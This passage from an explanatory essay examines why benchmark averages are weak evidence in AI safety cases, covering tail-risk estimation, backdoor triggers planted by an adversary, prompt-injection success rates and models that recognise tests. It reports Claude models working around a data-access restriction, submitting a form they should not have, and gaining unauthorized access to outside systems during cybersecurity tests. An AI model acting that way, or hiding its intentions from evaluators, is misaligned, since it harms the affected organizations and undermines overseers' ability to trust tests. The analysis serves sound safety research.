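| Splitting by severity | No progress | Every other reply is equally harmless, so no request is a step towards the failure |
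| Tail extrapolation | No warning | The tested requests have no chance of causing a deletion, so there is no trend to extend |
| Adversarial search using replies only | No failures | Getting eight of the nine digits right looks no different from getting none right |

Splitting would still fail with a different scale. If the tester ranked replies by length, for example, the method would move towards requests with long replies, which have nothing to do with the reference number. Reweighting replies would not help either, because steering changes the model's reply to a given request but does not put the right number into the request.

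Methods that use internal activity could succeed, depending on how the network recognises the number. Suppose it checks the first four digits and the last five separately, then combines the results. In a million requests, about 100 would match the first four digits and about ten would match the last five. A method that combined the two signals could estimate the failure rate at one in a billion even if the sample contained no deletions. A search with access to the same signals might find the number itself. But if the network recognises all nine digits in a single step, ordinary requests may produce no partial match to detect, and a method based on sampled activations would miss the failure too.

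The remaining option is to estimate the failure rate from the model's weights. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, so every method that needs an example will fail. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate if one treats the bits as random, which gives one in 2²⁵⁶.

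The same example shows why even a correct failure rate may not be enough. Someone could plant a failure by choosing a secret phrase, computing its scrambled form, and building a model that fails whenever an input produces that form. The estimate of one in 2²⁵⁶ would be about right for random inputs, but the model would fail every time that person typed the phrase. Wu and colleagues expect that handling networks chosen by an adversary will require information about how the adversary chose them.

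## Safety cases that rest on benchmark averages

A safety case has to connect its evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When the main evidence is a benchmark average, the argument has five steps:

1. The system has a low average failure rate on the benchmark.
2. The benchmark weights tasks roughly as deployment does, or the difference has a known limit.
3. No rare task carries an unacceptable risk of harm.
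4. The system behaves in use as it does in tests.
5. Therefore, the system is safe enough.

A low average failure rate, similar task weights and consistent behaviour together limit how often the system will fail in use, but not how much damage each failure will do. The argument therefore also needs a premise about harm. The benchmark score is evidence only for the low average, so the developer has to support the other premises in some other way.

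### What safety benchmarks measure

To show that the average is low, a developer needs enough test items, accurate grading and an upper bound at a stated confidence. Published benchmarks seldom supply all three. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on the share of items passed or failed. These benchmarks typically report that share without a confidence interval, although anyone who knows the number of independent items can calculate one.

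Most benchmarks also test only for problems their designers already knew about. In the same review, 170 benchmarks tested known risks with fixed triggers, such as a list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of known risks, and only two looked for kinds of failure nobody had foreseen.

A better safety score does not always mean a safer model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 studies critical of benchmarking, including one that found that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A new model may therefore score higher on safety largely because it is more capable overall.

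### From the benchmark to real traffic

The best evidence that a benchmark's weights match real use is a random sample of real traffic, as in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation study. A developer without such a sample can reweight the benchmark results by how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by the share of real queries that make such requests. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

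| Kind of request | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Answered, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The last column follows the formula, so it differs from the paper's printed results for violence and sexual content, which do not match the paper's own inputs. By the formula, the model would answer about 800 times as many sexual requests as requests about self-harm, mostly because users send far more of them. This estimate is a better guide to how often users see such answers than the refusal rates alone, but only if the benchmark's prompts resemble the real ones in each category. It also does not account for severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could do more damage than thousands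 of explicit stories.

Reweighting cannot help with requests that the benchmark leaves out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

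The gap may be wider for agents, which act through software tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks, and only five of them run agents in containerized or live environments. In 26 of the 40, the agent has only a narrow set of tools, so it may score well merely because it lacks the means to do harm.

### Severe harm on rare tasks

A developer can support the premise about harm by showing either that the system rarely fails on the dangerous tasks or that its failures there cannot do much damage. Both require identifying those tasks first. Safety engineers do this through *hazard analysis*, in which they list what could go wrong, judge how likely and how severe each outcome is, and decide how to control it.

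Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI have neglected this work. They object to calling a system safe just because its developer found no problems when testing it for release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. For an AI assistant, such decisions might include removing weapons-related material from the training data or denying the assistant access to bank accounts.

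Benchmarks are little help in judging how severe a harm would be. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they chose.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

A system that can recognise a test may behave differently in use, even on identical requests. The strongest evidence that it does not comes from comparing the failure rates a developer forecast before release with the rates in real traffic afterwards. Nobody had compared the results of the agent benchmarks in the *Taxonomy* survey with data on real incidents.

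Developers more often look for signs that a model has noticed the test, such as a remark in its reasoning about being tested. Anthropic's alignment researchers chose the main case studies for one set of audits from transcripts without such remarks, but acknowledged that this falls far short of ruling out subtler awareness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised them, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed (METR, 2026).

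### Arguing that a system cannot do something

Safety cases use benchmark averages in two kinds of argument. An *inability argument* uses low scores on tests of a dangerous ability as evidence that a system cannot do something dangerous, while a *reliability argument* uses high scores on tests of good behaviour as evidence that it will not.

A rare success is enough to defeat an inability argument. Suppose a model solves one of 50 hacking tasks every time and none of the others. Its average is 2%, but an attacker who needs that one task has a fully capable assistant. Rare successes also matter if they occur at random, because an attacker can keep trying. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are most worrying for tasks such as breaking into a computer, where the attacker can easily tell which attempt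 worked.

The score may also understate what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a system's abilities but not an upper bound.

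They make a partial exception for misuse by people. If evaluators are better than attackers at getting dangerous help from a model, their failure is some evidence that attackers will fail too. Evaluators can gain an advantage by using a version without safety training, or by training the model for the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights. For a system acting on its own, evaluators would have to find everything it can do, and nobody knows how to confirm that they have.

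A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), lists the assumptions behind an inability argument. The evaluators must have considered every important route to harm and brought out the model's full ability, and the test tasks must be necessary steps towards the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if they cannot justify them.

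Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to show what they cannot do. Developers then need harder tests or a different argument.

### Arguing that a system will not do something

A rare failure defeats a reliability argument based on a high score, such as a 99.9% rate of harmless replies. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than the 99.9% that passed, because a safety claim has to rule out such failures.

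Attackers can deliberately look for failures. In *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, although the success rate had been falling. If the attempts were independent, this would correspond to a success rate of 6.7% per attempt, so a test that tried each attack once would show the model resisting 93% of them.

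Failures can also happen without an attacker. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction on access to data. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal impact, but they contradict any claim that the model never takes such actions.

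Arguments about how a model behaves and arguments about what it is unable to do often depend on each other. Good results on behavioural tests are weak evidence about a model that can recognise the tests and hide its intentions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report therefore paired its alignment test results with a separate claim that the model was unable to undermine the tests.

### What developers infer from their tests

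Anthropic's documents from August and September 2026 combine averages with several other kinds of evidence. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes average rates of harmless replies and breaks results down by subject. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations, changes that an overall average could have hidden.

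Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 could help someone make a known biological or chemical weapon but not develop a novel one. The claim about novel weapons is an inability argument based on specific weaknesses that limit the model's ability to replace scarce experts, so it does not depend on an average alone. Anthropic also released the model with extra biological safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar approach, in which everyone can use Fable but only approved organizations can use Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

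Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues, in its discussion of misalignment, that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe in some of the remaining cases. The second claim is based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, an analysis of the actual training, and the alignment tests.

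A second source of evidence helps less if it shares a weakness with the first. Two checks that each miss a problem 20% of the time would both miss it 4% of the time if their errors were independent, but up to 20% of the time if they shared a blind spot. If a model could recognise tests, every check that relies on watching its behaviour could share such a blind spot.

Failures that no average would reveal can have serious consequences. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, because the search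 for transcripts with internet access had overlooked some of them. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious.

Four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do the same thing, so this is not a meaningful failure rate, but it shows why such events shouldn't be expected to move an average. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes to greater uncertainty after incident disclosures about cybersecurity tests.

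A safety case also needs evidence that its safeguards are running. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters for bioweapons content were off for 11 months of conversations with contractors, about 133 million exchanges. Any safety case that relied on those filters would have been wrong about that traffic, however well the filters performed in tests.

Outside review can catch some of these problems, depending on what the reviewers see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. Such a review can test the report's reasoning but cannot find a failure that the report omits. Independent checks are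 also scarce in research. Navaie's small pilot study of ten alignment papers found none that cited an independent check of its central claim.

### What European rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Eriksson and colleagues, who work for the European Commission, note that the Act relies on benchmarks in several places, including the rules for deciding which models pose systemic risks. The first two drafts of the Act's code of practice also named benchmarks as a way to assess risk.

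The final code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to more than reporting benchmark scores. They must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and reduce the chance that a test understates a model's abilities or that the model deceives its testers. They must also estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, and keep monitoring a model after release. These commitments address most of the gaps in an argument from averages. But the estimates may be qualitative, so a company can follow the code without setting a numerical limit on any rare failure.

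### In defence of averages

Averages do provide evidence about common harms. Kaur's calculations show that a few hundred clean prompts can be informative about harms that occur in at least 1% of cases. If a system does only low-stakes work, such as suggesting titles for photographs, a good average may be enough evidence for its safety case.

Rare failures also matter less when something else limits the damage. A coding assistant that occasionally deletes a file does much less harm if the company keeps backups. Bengio and colleagues call the general strategy *defence in depth*, in which developers combine several imperfect safeguards so that one can work when another fails.

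Demanding proof that a system will never cause serious harm would block every large language model, including those that do more good than harm. Suppose 100 people a month ask for urgent help, and an AI assistant raises the number who get adequate help from 60 to 90. Blocking the assistant because it fails the other ten would leave 30 more people without adequate help. Medicine does not demand such proof either. Navaie notes that clinical trials make claims about treatments more reliable even though the trials cannot cover every kind of patient.

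These are good reasons to reject worst-case proof as a general requirement, but they do not make the average sufficient. The 90 in that example is a result on a rare task, so a developer could learn it only by testing that task. Navaie suggests demanding stronger evidence where failures would be more severe and harder to reverse. Under that approach, the photograph system could launch on its average, while the emergency assistant would have to meet a stricter standard.

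A developer can also delay a release until its safeguards are ready. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

### A safety case for the running example

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. In the running example, suppose the assistant's developer and an outside panel agree on the claim that people with high-stakes requests will receive at most one harmful reply a month on average. The assistant gets about 100 such requests among a million.

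A case based on the average alone would go as follows:

1. Tests on a random sample of traffic show that at most 0.1% of requests fail.
2. Next month's traffic will have the same mix, and the assistant will behave in the same way.
3. The assistant will therefore fail at most about 1,000 requests next month.
4. Therefore, at most one high-stakes request will receive a harmful reply.

The last step does not follow, because all 100 high-stakes requests could be among the 1,000 failures. Comparing the system with an existing product would not fix the argument. Assistant B is no worse than assistant A on average, but it fails every high-stakes request. Developers often rely on this kind of comparison, according to Lee and colleagues, when they argue that a new system is "no worse than baseline".

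The repaired case keeps the average for ordinary requests and adds three parts.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | At most 0.1% of all requests fail | Random sample of real traffic | The traffic changes |
| Tail bound | At most 1% of high-stakes requests fail | Realistic examples with no failures | Real requests differ from the examples |
| Limit on harm | The assistant cannot take irreversible actions, and most people with high-stakes requests also see a helpline number | Software permissions and tests of a detector | Someone changes the permissions, or the detector is off |
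| Monitoring | The company will probably notice a large rise in failures | Monthly review of flagged requests | The detector or the reviewers miss the failures |

For the tail bound, the auditor tests the assistant directly on high-stakes requests. If it handles 299 realistic examples without a failure, its failure rate on such requests is at most 1% with 95% confidence, which meets the agreed standard of one failure a month. But the case now depends on two statistical bounds, and if each holds with 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%. Raising each to 97.5% restores the overall 95% and increases the number of examples the assistant must handle without a failure from 299 to 368.

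The detector shows the helpline number whenever it recognises a high-stakes request. Suppose it catches 90% of them. If the assistant and the detector fail independently, a person will receive a harmful reply without the number in at most 0.1% of high-stakes requests, or about once in ten months. But both may fail on the same unusual wording, so the rate could still be 1%. To establish the 0.1% figure without assuming independence, the auditor would have to test the assistant and detector together on about 3,000 high-stakes requests and find no case where both failed.

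Reviewers then check the requests that the detector flags. If it also flags 1% of ordinary requests, they will see about 10,000 requests a month, which is roughly a full-time job for one person at a minute each. About 90 of these will be high-stakes. The company could suspend the assistant's replies to high-stakes requests if reviewers find three or more failures in a month. At a true failure rate of 1%, this would happen by chance in about 6% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, the chance of a suspension within the first month would be about 83%, though several people would already have received harmful replies.

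The company also has to count the high-stakes requests, because if they became more common, the assistant could exceed one harmful reply a month even at the same failure rate. And it has to repeat the tests when the model changes. Lee and colleagues point out that many products run on another company's model, which can change without notice, so the developer should rerun the high-stakes examples regularly and keep them out of any training data.

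None of these tests covers a rare kind of request that nobody has listed. A bound on CVaR would help if the unlisted kind belonged to a larger group that the auditor could measure, and the estimation methods described earlier might find some other unlisted kinds. The restriction on irreversible actions applies whatever the user asks, so it protects against some failures that nobody has imagined, but it cannot stop the assistant from giving bad advice that someone then acts on.
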